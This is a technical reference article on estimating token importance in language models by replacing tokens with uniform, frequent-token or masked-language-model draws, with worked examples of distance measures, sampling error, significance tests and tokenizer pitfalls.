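# Choosing replacement tokens to measure token importance in language models: uniform, frequent-token and masked-language-model draws

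## What replacing a token can show about a language model

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. A simple scheme splits the sentence "The film was great fun." into six tokens: five words and a full stop. A model's vocabulary is the set of all tokens it can read and produce, typically tens of thousands. Token importance is how much a model's output depends on a particular token in the text. One way to estimate it is to replace that token with another and measure how much the output changes.

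Such estimates are useful for auditing models. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers requests for legal advice. An auditor would expect the answer to depend on the alleged crime. If it also depends on the person's name, the auditor has a reason to look further.

A next-token model takes the text so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The film was", it might give "great" and "good" high probabilities and "purple" a probability near zero. Multiplying the probabilities of each successive token in a response gives the probability of the whole response (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*). Chatbots use models of this type. A classifier takes a finished text and gives a probability to each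 of a few labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review.

A masked language model predicts missing tokens from the words on both sides. Given "The film was ___ fun.", it assigns each token a probability of filling the gap. As *Entropy-aware Masking for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) describes, a special mask token replaces some of the tokens during training, and the model learns to give the originals a high probability. The best-known example is BERT, which Google released in 2018.

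A replacement test measures how much a model (the tested model) depends on a particular token (the target token). The tested model is usually a next-token model or a classifier. A masked language model can supply the replacement tokens.

### Removing the token

An older approach, leave-one-out, deletes the target token or replaces it with a fixed blank symbol, then records the change in output. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applied it to film reviews, erasing one word at a time and computing the relative change in the log-probability of the correct sentiment label. The word "greatest" scored about 9.5 in a network that reads the sentence in both directions and 0.7 in a simpler recurrent network, so a word's importance depends on the model as well as the text. Some scores were negative. Erasing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead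 comedy of the summer" made the correct, strongly positive label more probable, presumably because the network had treated the word as an insult.

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) counts dozens of methods that use this before-and-after difference, and researchers still use it. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) replaces one token of a model's written reasoning with a padding token, a filler normally used to make the texts in a batch equal in length, and measures how the probabilities of the outcome change. *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses the end-of-sequence token as the replacement.

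Deleting a token has the drawback of shortening the text. Without "film", the example sentence becomes "The was great fun", and every later word moves one place to the left. Language models use the positions of tokens as well as their identities, so the change in output mixes the effect of the missing word with that of the shift. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026), which scores stretches of a model's reasoning by masking them, uses placeholders of the same length for this reason.

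Deletion also tends to break the grammar. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes a set of sentences that its authors damaged by inserting random tokens, deleting tokens or shuffling them. In 5,000 of the resulting pairs, a language model classified about 94% of the damaged sentences as ungrammatical. That figure covers all the kinds of damage, and the deletions removed up to five tokens at a time, so the rate for a single deletion could well be lower. "The film was fun.", for example, is still grammatical after "great" is deleted. Importance scores based on deletion therefore also reflect whether removing a word breaks the grammar.

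Replacing a token with a blank symbol preserves the input's length and the positions of the other tokens, but many models have never learned what the symbol means. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give the example of a BERT model that a developer has fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of single words. To score a word, the developer replaces it with the mask token, so every blanked input is the same lone mask token, which never occurred in the sentiment data. The model's output for this input depends largely on the starting weights and the training settings, yet every importance score is measured against it.

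The objection is weaker for models that were pretrained with the mask token. Hase and colleagues found that the mask token disturbed classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa less than most other ways of removing words. Even for BERT, though, the mask token appears in training but not in ordinary use. To narrow that gap, BERT's training scheme leaves some of the tokens selected for prediction unchanged and replaces others with random ones (*Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, 2022). A next-token model trained without a mask token has no such preparation.

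### Inputs unlike the training data

Broken sentences and unfamiliar blanks are both out-of-distribution inputs, meaning they are unlike the inputs the model was trained on. When a model has been trained further on a specific task, Hase and colleagues compare inputs with the data from that further training. The model's response to an out-of-distribution input may reflect how unusual the input is rather than the loss of the information that the target token carried.

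In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020), a sentiment classifier gave the review "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. The probability fell to 0.890 when a padding token replaced the second comma, but only to 0.977 when the word "a" replaced it. A comma carries almost no sentiment, so most of the fall to 0.890 seems to be a reaction to the padding token itself. This is a single sentence chosen as an illustration, but neural networks in general tend to give lower probabilities to their predictions on unfamiliar inputs, which inflates the importance scores of unimportant tokens.

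Researchers disagree about why it is a problem to test a model on unusual inputs. A common argument is that the tester cannot tell whether the output changed because information was removed or because the input looked odd. Hase and colleagues find this argument too weak because, for a single trained model, the change in the input caused the change in the prediction. They object instead that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. On inputs unlike any in that data, the random seed and the designers' choices have much more influence on the output, and therefore on the score.

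Their version seems more useful to testers because it makes the seriousness of the problem depend on the purpose of the test. Corrupted text is appropriate for testing how a model copes with corrupted text, but strange inputs are a much more serious problem for someone who wants to know what the model gets from the word "great" in an ordinary review.

Replacing the target token with another token from the vocabulary solves part of this problem. The text keeps its length, the other tokens keep their positions, and no special blank appears. Replacement also changes the meaning of the test, because it compares the text with texts that have something else in the token's place, whereas leave-one-out compares it with a text that lacks the token. But an ordinary token can still produce a strange sentence. "The film was carburettor fun." contains only English words, yet it is unlikely to resemble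 anything in a collection of film reviews. The strangeness of the altered texts depends on where the replacements come from.

### The sensitivity score and the three filters

Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be the original text and $f(x)$ the tested model's output, for instance its probabilities for the next token or for a set of labels. Write $x_{i \to v}$ for the same text with token $v$ in position $i$. Let $d$ be a distance between two outputs, and let $q$ be a probability distribution over the vocabulary $V$. The sensitivity score of token $i$ is the expected distance between the original output and the output after a replacement drawn from $q$:

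$$S_i(q) = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim q}\left[\, d\big(f(x),\, f(x_{i \to v})\big) \,\right] = \sum_{v \in V} q(v)\, d\big(f(x),\, f(x_{i \to v})\big)$$

A token's importance is the average size of the change in the model's output across all possible replacements, weighted by the probability of drawing each one. A perturbation filter, or filter for short, is a choice of $q$. It determines which tokens may replace the target token and with what probability.

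A token's importance score can depend heavily on how likely each replacement is. Suppose that a classifier gives "The film was great fun." a probability of 0.95 of being positive, and that only three replacements for "great" are possible. The probability is 0.93 with "good", 0.20 with "no" and 0.70 with "table", so the distances from the original are 0.02, 0.75 and 0.25. If the three replacements are equally likely, the score is 0.34. If "good" has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each, the score is 0.068, one fifth as large for the same model and sentence.

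Because a distance is never negative, the score gives the size of an effect but not its direction. The signed differences of Li and colleagues showed that "bonehead" was making the network less likely to choose the right label, which the sensitivity score could not have shown. The order of averaging also matters. The sensitivity score averages distances, while the input marginalization of Kim and colleagues averages the outputs first and then compares that average with the original output.

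The formula is close to Rauba and colleagues' definition, except that they define sensitivity by very small changes to a token and divide the change in output by the size of the change in input. In practice, they swap the token for its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, a numerical map on which tokens of related meaning tend to lie close together. This map is separate from the tested model because they assume that the tester has no access to the model's internals. Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, always use the single nearest token, which amounts to a $q$ with all its probability on that token. Replacing a token with a near neighbour shows more about how a model reacts to slight changes of wording than about how it reacts when the token's meaning disappears.

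This reference concerns three broader filters:

| Filter | Source of the replacement | Question that the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform filter | Any token in the vocabulary, all equally likely | How far does the output move when an arbitrary token stands here? |
| Frequent-token filter | The tokens that occur most often in the data subset under study | How far does the output move when a token common in this data stands here, whether or not it fits? |
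| Masked-language-model filter (MLM filter) | The top predictions of a masked language model for this position | How far does the output move when another token that suits the sentence stands here? |

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) used uniform draws on passages that a model had memorised. The researchers replaced one token at a time in a 50-token opening with a random token from the vocabulary and let the model continue the text. For a few distinctive tokens, some of them early in the opening, a single replacement lowered the exact-match score for the next 50 tokens by as much as 45. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) also uses uniform draws, to study robustness, but may replace many tokens of a text at once.

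The experiment most similar to frequent-token replacement is in *BERT as a Teacher* (2020), which draws each replacement word in proportion to its frequency in the whole collection of texts. These draws are mostly common words but can include rare ones, which the frequent-token filter excludes. Kim and colleagues' method is based on predictions from a masked language model. Such predictions are also used in research on adversarial attacks, which change a few tokens to make a model fail. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) survey these attacks in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*. They describe choosing freely from all tokens as the most effective way to achieve an attacker's aim, but also the most likely to ruin the sentence. Language-model predictions fit the context better but take more computation. The survey describes the best way to choose replacements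 as an open problem.

The uniform and frequent-token filters use a $q$ that ignores the rest of the sentence, while the MLM filter conditions $q$ on it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the same distinction for importance measures in general, between marginal and conditional treatments of absent features. They point out that the two agree only when the features are statistically independent. The words of a sentence are far from independent, since "The film was great" makes "fun" much more probable than "carburettor". We should therefore expect the filters to give different scores even when every calculation is correct, and a sensitivity score means little unless the tester reports which filter was used.

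### Importance to the model and importance to a reader

A reader of "The film was great fun." would probably pick out "great" and "fun" as the words that matter, but the tested model may depend on something else. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and they consider a plausible but unfaithful one potentially the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds right but does not describe how the model reached that prediction.

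They conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model worked would need no explanation. This rule is easy to break. Kim and colleagues, for example, criticise the padding-token method for giving high scores to punctuation and to the word "to", which they regard as uninformative. Given the comma example, they may well be right about their classifiers, but a comma's lack of meaning for readers is not evidence that it has little effect on a model.

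*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that high importance scores in reasoning models were concentrated on whitespace and delimiters as well as on the question itself. For example, 29.5% of the indent token's occurrences scored in the top 5%. The researchers also intervened on the model's internal activity at such tokens, and in the example they present, the output shifted in the direction the scores implied. One example cannot establish how often this happens, but it suggests that some of the high scores on seemingly empty tokens reflect a real effect on the output.

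Replacing tokens can show which ones matter even in text where readers have no intuition about it. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) examines algorithm-generated prompts that look largely like gibberish. The researchers tried many substitutes at each position to separate filler tokens, which many other tokens could replace without changing the model's continuation, from key tokens, which few could. Tokens that resembled ordinary language tended to be key tokens.

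Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing, because any explanation simplifies the model and so fails on at least one input. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of similar inputs, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view. By that standard, a filter may give trustworthy scores for the sentiment of film reviews but poor ones for question answering, so a tester has to check it on the kind of text being tested.

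## Running the test, from the original sentence to a score

The procedure is the same for all three filters:

1. Choose the position $i$ of the target token.
2. Draw $k$ replacement tokens $v_1, \dots, v_k$ from the filter.
3. Run the tested model on the original text and on each altered text.
4. Measure the distance between each new output and the original one.
5. Average the distances.
6. Compare the average with a baseline.

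The average is an estimate of the sensitivity score:

$$\hat{S}_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} d\big(f(x),\, f(x_{i \to v_j})\big)$$

Each step leaves the tester some choices, and two testers who choose differently can get different scores for the same token.

### Choosing the position and checking the tokens

The tester should split the text into tokens with the tested model's own tokenizer. Auditors of closed models sometimes use a general rule instead. Rauba and colleagues' code splits a prompt into words, numbers and punctuation marks, then averages the scores of every occurrence of the same word. In their contract example, "Company" occurs four times and gets a single score. A single score per word is convenient for highlighting words on a page, but it hides cases where only one occurrence matters.

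Words split into several tokens need more care. Shilpika and colleagues scored prompts built from labelled parts such as "Passage:" and "Question:". The models split "Passage" into two tokens, which scored lower than the unsplit "Question". "Sentence" scored lower in GPT-Neo, which split it in two, than in models that kept it whole. These comparisons are only suggestive because they are between different words or different models. A plausible explanation is that when a tester replaces one piece of a word, the model may still be able to infer the word from the remaining piece. A low score for each piece therefore doesn't show that the word is unimportant. The tester can replace all the pieces together, using the same number of new tokens, or test only words that are single tokens.

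Replacing one token of a word can also create a word that doesn't exist. Shilpika and colleagues changed "Passage" to "Passentence" by swapping its second token. A small Llama model had given a muddled reply to the original prompt, but it gave a coherent one after the change. It gave the same coherent reply when they used the whole word "Sentence".

Spaces can also cause mistakes. In many vocabularies the space before a word is part of the token, so " great" and "great" are separate entries. If a tester replaces " great" with "table", without the space, the example sentence becomes "The film wastable fun." The tokenizer may then split "wastable" into pieces other than "was" and "table".

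To catch this, the tester turns the altered tokens back into text, tokenizes it again and compares the result with the intended sequence. If the lengths differ, later tokens have moved. Checking that every token matches is safer, because a new split can happen to have the right length. A hosted model that receives text will process whatever tokens the new split produces, which may not include the intended replacement. A model that receives token numbers directly will process the intended tokens, but its tokenizer would never produce that sequence from text, which makes the input stranger.

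The simplest remedy is to discard a replacement that fails the check and draw again. A uniform draw then covers only the tokens that pass the check instead of the whole vocabulary, so the tester should report what share of the draws failed.

### Drawing the replacements and running the model

Random draws are unnecessary when the list of candidates is short. If a filter allows ten tokens, the tester can run all ten and weight each distance by the token's probability to get the exact score. A uniform filter over 50,000 tokens would need 50,000 runs for each position, so sampling is the practical choice. Shilpika and colleagues define their score as a sum over the whole vocabulary, but they worked with seven short prompts and models of at most 1.7 billion parameters.

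The tester must also decide whether the original token can replace itself. Replacing a token with itself always produces a distance of zero, which lowers the score. This is one reason to remove the original token and rescale the other probabilities, as *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023) does when it ranks substitute words. For the uniform and frequent-token filters, using the same $k$ replacements at every position also helps, so that two positions don't differ just because one drew stranger tokens.

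If the tested model's probabilities are available, one run per altered text gives the whole next-token distribution with no randomness. The tester still has to decide where in the text to read it. A next-token model predicts each token from the ones before it, so replacing a token can affect any later prediction but no earlier one. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that differed in one or a few tokens and recorded how well four models predicted each token. The tokens that differed rarely accounted for the whole change. On two grammar tasks they explained at most half of it, and for three of the models a small part fell on the full stop. A tester who reads the output at a single position can miss such effects.

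A broader option is to keep the model's original response fixed, feed it in after each altered prompt and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Shilpika and colleagues use this method. They divide the probability of the response given the original prompt by its probability when the target token could be anything, and the logarithm of that ratio is the token's score. A negative score means that other tokens would have made the response more probable. They found the muddled reply because the second token of "Passage" had a negative score in the Llama model. Because the response is fixed, this method doesn't show what the model would have written instead.

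### Measuring the change

The simplest measure is the change in the probability of one chosen token, such as the one the model originally ranked highest. It is easy to explain and needs only one number from the model. But it gives equal weight to changes that may differ greatly in importance. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 and a fall from 0.60 to 0.51 are both 0.09, but in the first case the total probability of all other tokens rises tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.10.

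Log-odds distinguish the two cases more clearly. The log-odds of a token with probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and they fall by 2.40 in the first case and by 0.37 in the second. They suit predictions that are close to certain because they magnify small changes near 0 and 1, but this also makes tiny changes there look large.

Both measures miss anything that happens among the other tokens. Hellinger distance and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compare the whole distributions $p$ and $r$ before and after the replacement. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) uses this form of the squared Hellinger distance:

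$$H^2(p, r) = 1 - \sum_{v \in V} \sqrt{p(v)\, r(v)}$$

The KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, r) = \sum_{v \in V} p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{r(v)}$$

Suppose that only four tokens can follow "The film was great", and that the tester replaces "great" with "good" and then with "long". With invented probabilities:

| Next token | After "great" | After "good" | After "long" |
|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
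| "fun" | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| "and" | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| "but" | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

The four measures give these results, with the full stop as the chosen token:

| Measure | "great" to "good" | "great" to "long" |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability | 0.10 | 0 |
| Fall in log-odds | 0.41 | 0 |
| Hellinger distance $H$ | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| KL divergence | 0.02 | 0.45 |

The word "long" has no effect on the single-token measures. It has by far the larger effect on the other two, because "but" has taken most of the probability that "fun" had.

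Hellinger distance is usually safer to average than KL divergence. It lies between 0 and 1 and is symmetric, whereas KL divergence has no upper limit and depends on which distribution comes first. If the probability of "fun" fell from 0.30 to one in a thousand, its term in the KL sum would be 1.7. If it fell to one in a million, the term would be 3.8, although the word is very unlikely in both cases. The squared Hellinger distance would differ by less than 0.02 between the two cases. A few replacements of this kind can therefore dominate an average of KL divergences. The squared Hellinger distance is never more than half the KL divergence. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) uses this inequality in a proof. KL divergence is still reasonable for giving extra weight to outputs that the replacement makes almost impossible. Both measures require probabilities for the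 whole vocabulary, which many hosted models don't provide.

Whole-vocabulary measures have their own weakness, because they count a shift between synonyms as much as a shift between opposite answers. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model works out where a footballer called Claire ends up after a series of swaps. At the start of one sentence, the model gave "At" a probability of 0.252, "After" 0.222 and "Now" 0.173, and all three led to the same conclusion. Earlier in the same answer, it had chosen between "left" and "right", which led to different conclusions. Small random changes to the numerical representations of the earlier tokens hardly affected the probability of "At", but they lowered "left" from 0.773 to 0.696 and raised "right" from 0.222 to 0.295.

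When the tester knows which outcomes matter, measuring them directly is better. In this example, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of "left" and "right" fell from 1.25 to 0.86, and probability shifts among synonyms elsewhere in the vocabulary would not have affected it.

### How many draws are enough

The average over $k$ random draws has a typical sampling error of $s/\sqrt{k}$, called the standard error, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the distances. Halving the standard error requires four times as many draws.

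The film-review example in the previous section had three equally likely replacements, with distances of 0.02, 0.75 and 0.25. The true score is 0.34 and the standard deviation is 0.305, which gives:

| Draws $k$ | Standard error | Approximate 95% range around the score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.096 | ± 0.19 |
| 25 | 0.061 | ± 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.030 | ± 0.06 |
| 400 | 0.015 | ± 0.03 |

Ten draws are enough to distinguish a token that scores 0.34 from one that scores almost nothing. Ranking two tokens with similar scores takes far more draws, because both scores have errors. If both have this standard deviation and the tester draws separately for each, the tester needs about 300 draws per token for a difference of 0.05 to be twice its standard error.

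Rare replacements with large effects are harder to deal with. When "good" had a probability of 90% and "no" and "table" had 5% each, the true score was 0.068, and more than half of it came from "no". About 28% of tests with 25 draws would not include "no". Those tests would give an average of about 0.03, with misleadingly small standard errors because the largest distance was missing from the sample. The tester could run all three candidates here. With a longer list, a sensible compromise is to run all of the most probable candidates and sample from the rest.

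These figures cover only the error from drawing replacements for one text. More draws would not show whether the same word matters in another sentence.

### When the model returns only sampled text

Many hosted models return text without probabilities, and the text varies from one request to the next. Comparing one answer from before the replacement with one from after it therefore can't separate the token's effect from this variation. A crude solution is to count exact matches, which Shilpika and colleagues did as a supplementary check. But exact matching would treat "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" as different answers, although they give the same advice. Rauba and colleagues use this pair to argue for comparing meanings.

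In distribution-based sensitivity analysis, the tester sends the unchanged prompt to the model many times, then does the same with each altered prompt. The method's code collects 40 answers per prompt at the standard sampling temperature of 1. A separate embedding model converts each answer into a vector so that the tester can measure how similar any two answers are. The similarities among the answers to the unchanged prompt form a null distribution, which shows how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same. The tester compares this with the distribution of similarities between those answers and the answers to each altered prompt.

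The size of the effect is the energy distance:

$$E = 2A - B - C$$

Here $A$ is the average distance between an original answer and a new one, $B$ is the average distance among the original answers, and $C$ is the average distance among the new ones. If $A$ is 0.30, $B$ is 0.20 and $C$ is 0.22, then $E$ is 0.18. If the replacement makes no difference, $E$ should be close to zero. The published code, which uses distances, is a better guide for implementation than the formula in the paper's main text, which uses similarities. With cosine similarity, that formula reverses the sign of $E$.

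A permutation test then checks whether $E$ is larger than chance would explain. The tester splits all 80 answers at random into two groups of 40 and recalculates $E$, repeating this 500 times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an $E$ at least as large as the real one. This works because, if the replacement had no effect, it would not matter which prompt an answer came from. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, point out that the tester has to shuffle the answers, not the similarities, because the similarities are not independent of one another.

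That paper also gives a better formula for the p-value. If $c$ of $B$ random splits reach the observed value, the p-value is $(1 + c)/(1 + B)$, which can never be zero. With 500 splits, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002. This minimum matters when a tester scores every word in a prompt. In a prompt of 50 words where no word has any effect, independent tests at the 0.05 level would produce at least one false alarm 92% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which the paper recommends as a default, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.001. A p-value from 500 splits can't be that small, so the tester would need at least 999 splits.

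A more serious flaw in the token-importance method is that it averages the p-values over a word's replacements, and an average of p-values is not a p-value. If one replacement changes the answers drastically and has a p-value of 0.002, while two others have 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.37 and the word appears unimportant. It would be better to report each replacement separately, or to average the energy distances and test that average by shuffling all the answers among all the groups. In one example, a clinical note, Rauba and colleagues found that none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect and took this as confirmation that the model was stable, but the test could have missed a real effect.

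The results also depend on what the embedding model can distinguish. A non-significant result means only that the test found no shift in the similarities, so the wording of the answers may still have changed. In the hypothesis-testing paper, Rauba and colleagues found changes harder to detect in longer prompts. The method also requires a lot of computation. Scoring 50 words with three replacements each and 40 answers per prompt takes 6,040 answers, whereas a model that reports probabilities would need 151 runs. The extra computation is worthwhile mainly when probabilities are unavailable or when the tester cares about the meaning of long answers.

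### Comparing the score with a baseline

A score of 0.34 means little by itself. The easiest comparison is with the scores of other tokens in the same text, computed with the same filter and distance measure. This ranks the tokens but cannot show whether even the top one matters much. A matched random control is more informative when the tester is studying a particular group of tokens. For example, *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021) dropped distant tokens that reappeared in the text to be predicted, and as a control dropped the same number of random tokens.

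A significance test is a poor substitute for such comparisons, because with enough data it will detect differences that don't matter to users. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a Llama model whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, then asked about "R.A. Fisher". With 168,700 answers to each version, the share of "yes" was 0.870 for one and 0.948 for the other, and the p-value was nearly zero. One description of the experiment also changes "great" to "a great man", so the dots may not be the only cause of the gap. Either way, few users would consider the two questions different.

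Their solution is to collect harmless rewordings of the original question and estimate the share of "yes" answers for each. A new question counts as different only if its share is far enough from that of every rewording. The same idea works for token replacement. The tester makes several changes that should not matter and uses the resulting distances as the baseline. The tester should decide which changes count as harmless before seeing the scores. If the number of answers per rewording stays the same, a longer list of rewordings makes it more likely that one noisy estimate will fall close to the new question's share by chance and hide a real difference.

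It also helps to include a change that ought to matter. In medical prompts, Rauba and colleagues changed some details that should not affect the recommendation, such as the patient's name, and others that should, such as cholesterol. If a test cannot distinguish the two kinds of change, a low score for some other token is weak evidence that the token doesn't affect the model's output.

### Replacing several tokens together

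Single-token scores do not generally add up to the effect of replacing several tokens at once. In "The film was great, really great", replacing either "great" leaves the other in place, so each may score low even if replacing both would change the output completely. The scores can also add up to more than the joint effect when the answer depends on two pieces of information. If a calculation requires a price and a quantity, replacing either number might reduce the probability of the right answer from 0.90 to nearly zero. The two scores then add up to about 1.80, but replacing both numbers cannot reduce the probability by more than 0.90.

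In *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly additivity breaks down as more tokens are replaced. Using 200 mathematics problems and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, they replaced between 2 and 32 prompt tokens together and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. Their error measure runs from 0, for perfect agreement, to 1. They also checked whether the joint and summed effects gave the same ranking of response tokens by how strongly each was affected.

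| Result | 2 tokens replaced | 32 tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the summed effects | 0.213 | 0.619 |
| Rank correlation | 0.795 | 0.481 |
| Overlap among the most affected quarter of response tokens | 0.820 | 0.601 |

The sum was already noticeably wrong for two tokens. With 32 tokens, it was a poor estimate of the size of the effect, though the overlap was still well above the 0.25 expected by chance. The error reached 0.711 when 90% of the eligible prompt tokens were replaced.

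These figures do not apply directly to sensitivity scores, because Wu and colleagues measured how prompt tokens influence the training signal from each response token, not how they change the model's output. Another reason not to add sensitivity scores is that they discard the direction of each effect, so two changes that cancel out would both count towards the sum.

To measure how much a phrase matters, a tester should therefore replace the whole phrase and score it as one unit. Subtracting the separate scores from the joint score roughly indicates how much the tokens overlap or depend on each other. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since a text of 20 tokens has 190 pairs and more than a million subsets. Wu and colleagues sampled three random subsets of each size for each problem.

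### What to record

Another person can repeat the test only if the tester keeps more than the final scores. The record should include:

- **Model and text:** the exact version of the tested model and its tokenizer, the full input including any hidden instructions or chat formatting, and the token numbers and positions tested.
- **Replacements:** the candidate list with its probabilities, whether it includes the original token, the random seed, every token drawn, and every draw rejected by the re-encoding check.
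- **Output:** where in the text the tester read the output, the distance used, the direction and logarithm base for KL divergence, and whether a Hellinger score is squared.
- **Sampled answers:** the temperature, the maximum length, the number of answers per prompt, the answers themselves, the embedding model and the number of random splits.
- **Results:** the distance for every single draw, the standard error, the baseline changes and their scores, and any correction for testing many tokens.

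The individual distances are especially useful because they let others recalculate the average with different weights or see whether one replacement produced most of the score. Saved answers matter most for hosted models, which a provider may change or withdraw. Fixing the test cases in advance is also good practice. Wu and colleagues, for example, selected their 200 problems with a recorded seed before taking any measurements.

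## Replacing the token with a uniform draw from the vocabulary

Under the uniform filter, every token has probability $q(v) = 1/|V|$. The tester draws a replacement by numbering the tokens and picking a number at random. In a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, "good" and a fragment of a Georgian word each have a 1 in 200,000 chance of replacing "great".

### What a typical draw looks like

Yesilyurt (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering the OpenAI's GPT-5 Tokenizer*, counted the tokens in a vocabulary that OpenAI published and used for models from GPT-4o to GPT-5:

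| Kind of token | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Latin alphabet | 118,902 | 59.5% |
| Cyrillic | 14,111 | 7.1% |
| Arabic | 7,985 | 4.0% |
| Chinese characters | 7,165 | 3.6% |
| Devanagari (used for Hindi) | 3,947 | 2.0% |
| Korean, Hebrew, Georgian, Bengali and Armenian | 10,623 | 5.3% |
| Everything else | about 36,000 | 18% |
| Byte sequences that are not valid text | 1,562 | 0.8% |

About four in ten draws would put something other than Latin letters into an English sentence, such as a run of 128 spaces or a line of 112 dashes. Some of the tokens in Latin letters are not English either, such as the German "Wahrscheinlichkeit" (probability), the Dutch "verantwoordelijkheid" (responsibility) and ".onreadystatechange", a piece of JavaScript.

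Many other tokens are pieces of words. The usual algorithm for building a vocabulary starts from single bytes, repeatedly joins neighbouring pieces into longer ones, and keeps the intermediate pieces. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains "TheNitrome", which Land and Bartolo (2024) identify in *Fishing for Magikarp* as a leftover from building the username "TheNitromeFan".

The share of Chinese tokens in the vocabulary differs between models. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) reports that about 28,000 of GLM-4's 150,000 tokens (19%) are Chinese, compared with about 21,000 of the 256,000 tokens (8%) in the first two generations of Google's Gemma. The same English sentence would therefore receive Chinese replacements more than twice as often in GLM-4 than in Gemma, which makes importance scores from uniform draws hard to compare across models.

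Uniform draws also look very unlike ordinary text because they ignore how often each token occurs. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that single-byte tokens, mostly digits and punctuation, make up 18% of the tokens in English web text under the Qwen3.8 tokenizer. A uniform draw picks one only about once in 970 tries, because they are just 256 of the 248,077 tokens in the vocabulary.

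### Tokens to leave out

The tester should draw from the tokenizer's list of tokens, after removing the reserved ones. The simplest mistake is to take the vocabulary size from the model's embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token. Qwen3.8's matrix has 248,320 rows, but the last 243 are untrained padding that no text can select. MiniCPM5-2B has 478 reserved tokens whose input rows are exactly zero, according to Zhang and colleagues, so drawing one blanks the position instead of filling it.

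Control symbols should also be excluded from the draw. An end-of-document marker in the middle of a sentence may lead the model to treat the rest as a new text. The change in output would then have little to do with the target token.

Under-trained tokens are harder to find. Developers often build a tokenizer from different data than they use to train the model, so some tokens occur rarely or never in training. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which can set off strange behaviour. Land and Bartolo searched for such tokens by looking for unusual rows in the embedding matrix, then gave the model repetitive prompts that make it very likely to produce an ordinary token. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. Such tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary, with 556 confirmed in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The list is specific to each model.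 The 2-billion-parameter Gemma had 3,161 and the 7-billion-parameter version had 800, although both have a vocabulary of 256,000. These counts leave out fragments of characters and tokens that no text can produce, so they understate the number of unsuitable replacements.

How much under-trained tokens matter depends on the distance measure. If 1% of tokens are under-trained, 25 draws have a 22% chance of including at least one. With Hellinger distance, these tokens can contribute at most 0.01 to the true score, and a single one can add at most 0.04 to an average of 25 draws. KL divergence has no such limit, which is a good reason to filter them out before drawing.

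### Why testers use it anyway

Drawing replacements uniformly from the vocabulary requires no second model, so a proposal model's biases cannot affect the score, and all the computation goes into running the tested model. The draw does not depend on context, so one list of 25 tokens can serve every position in every sentence. Anyone with the same tokenizer and list can repeat the test exactly. If a masked language model chose the replacements, they would also have to match its version and settings.

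Uniform draws also usually change the model's output a lot. *How Perturbations Propagate* measured how much GPT-2's generated text changed when its input was altered, on a scale from 0 for identical text to 1. The change was 0.58 when uniform draws replaced 30% of tokens, compared with 0.42 when 30% of words were selected for replacement by synonyms. A large change is easier to distinguish from random variation, particularly when a hosted model returns only sampled text.

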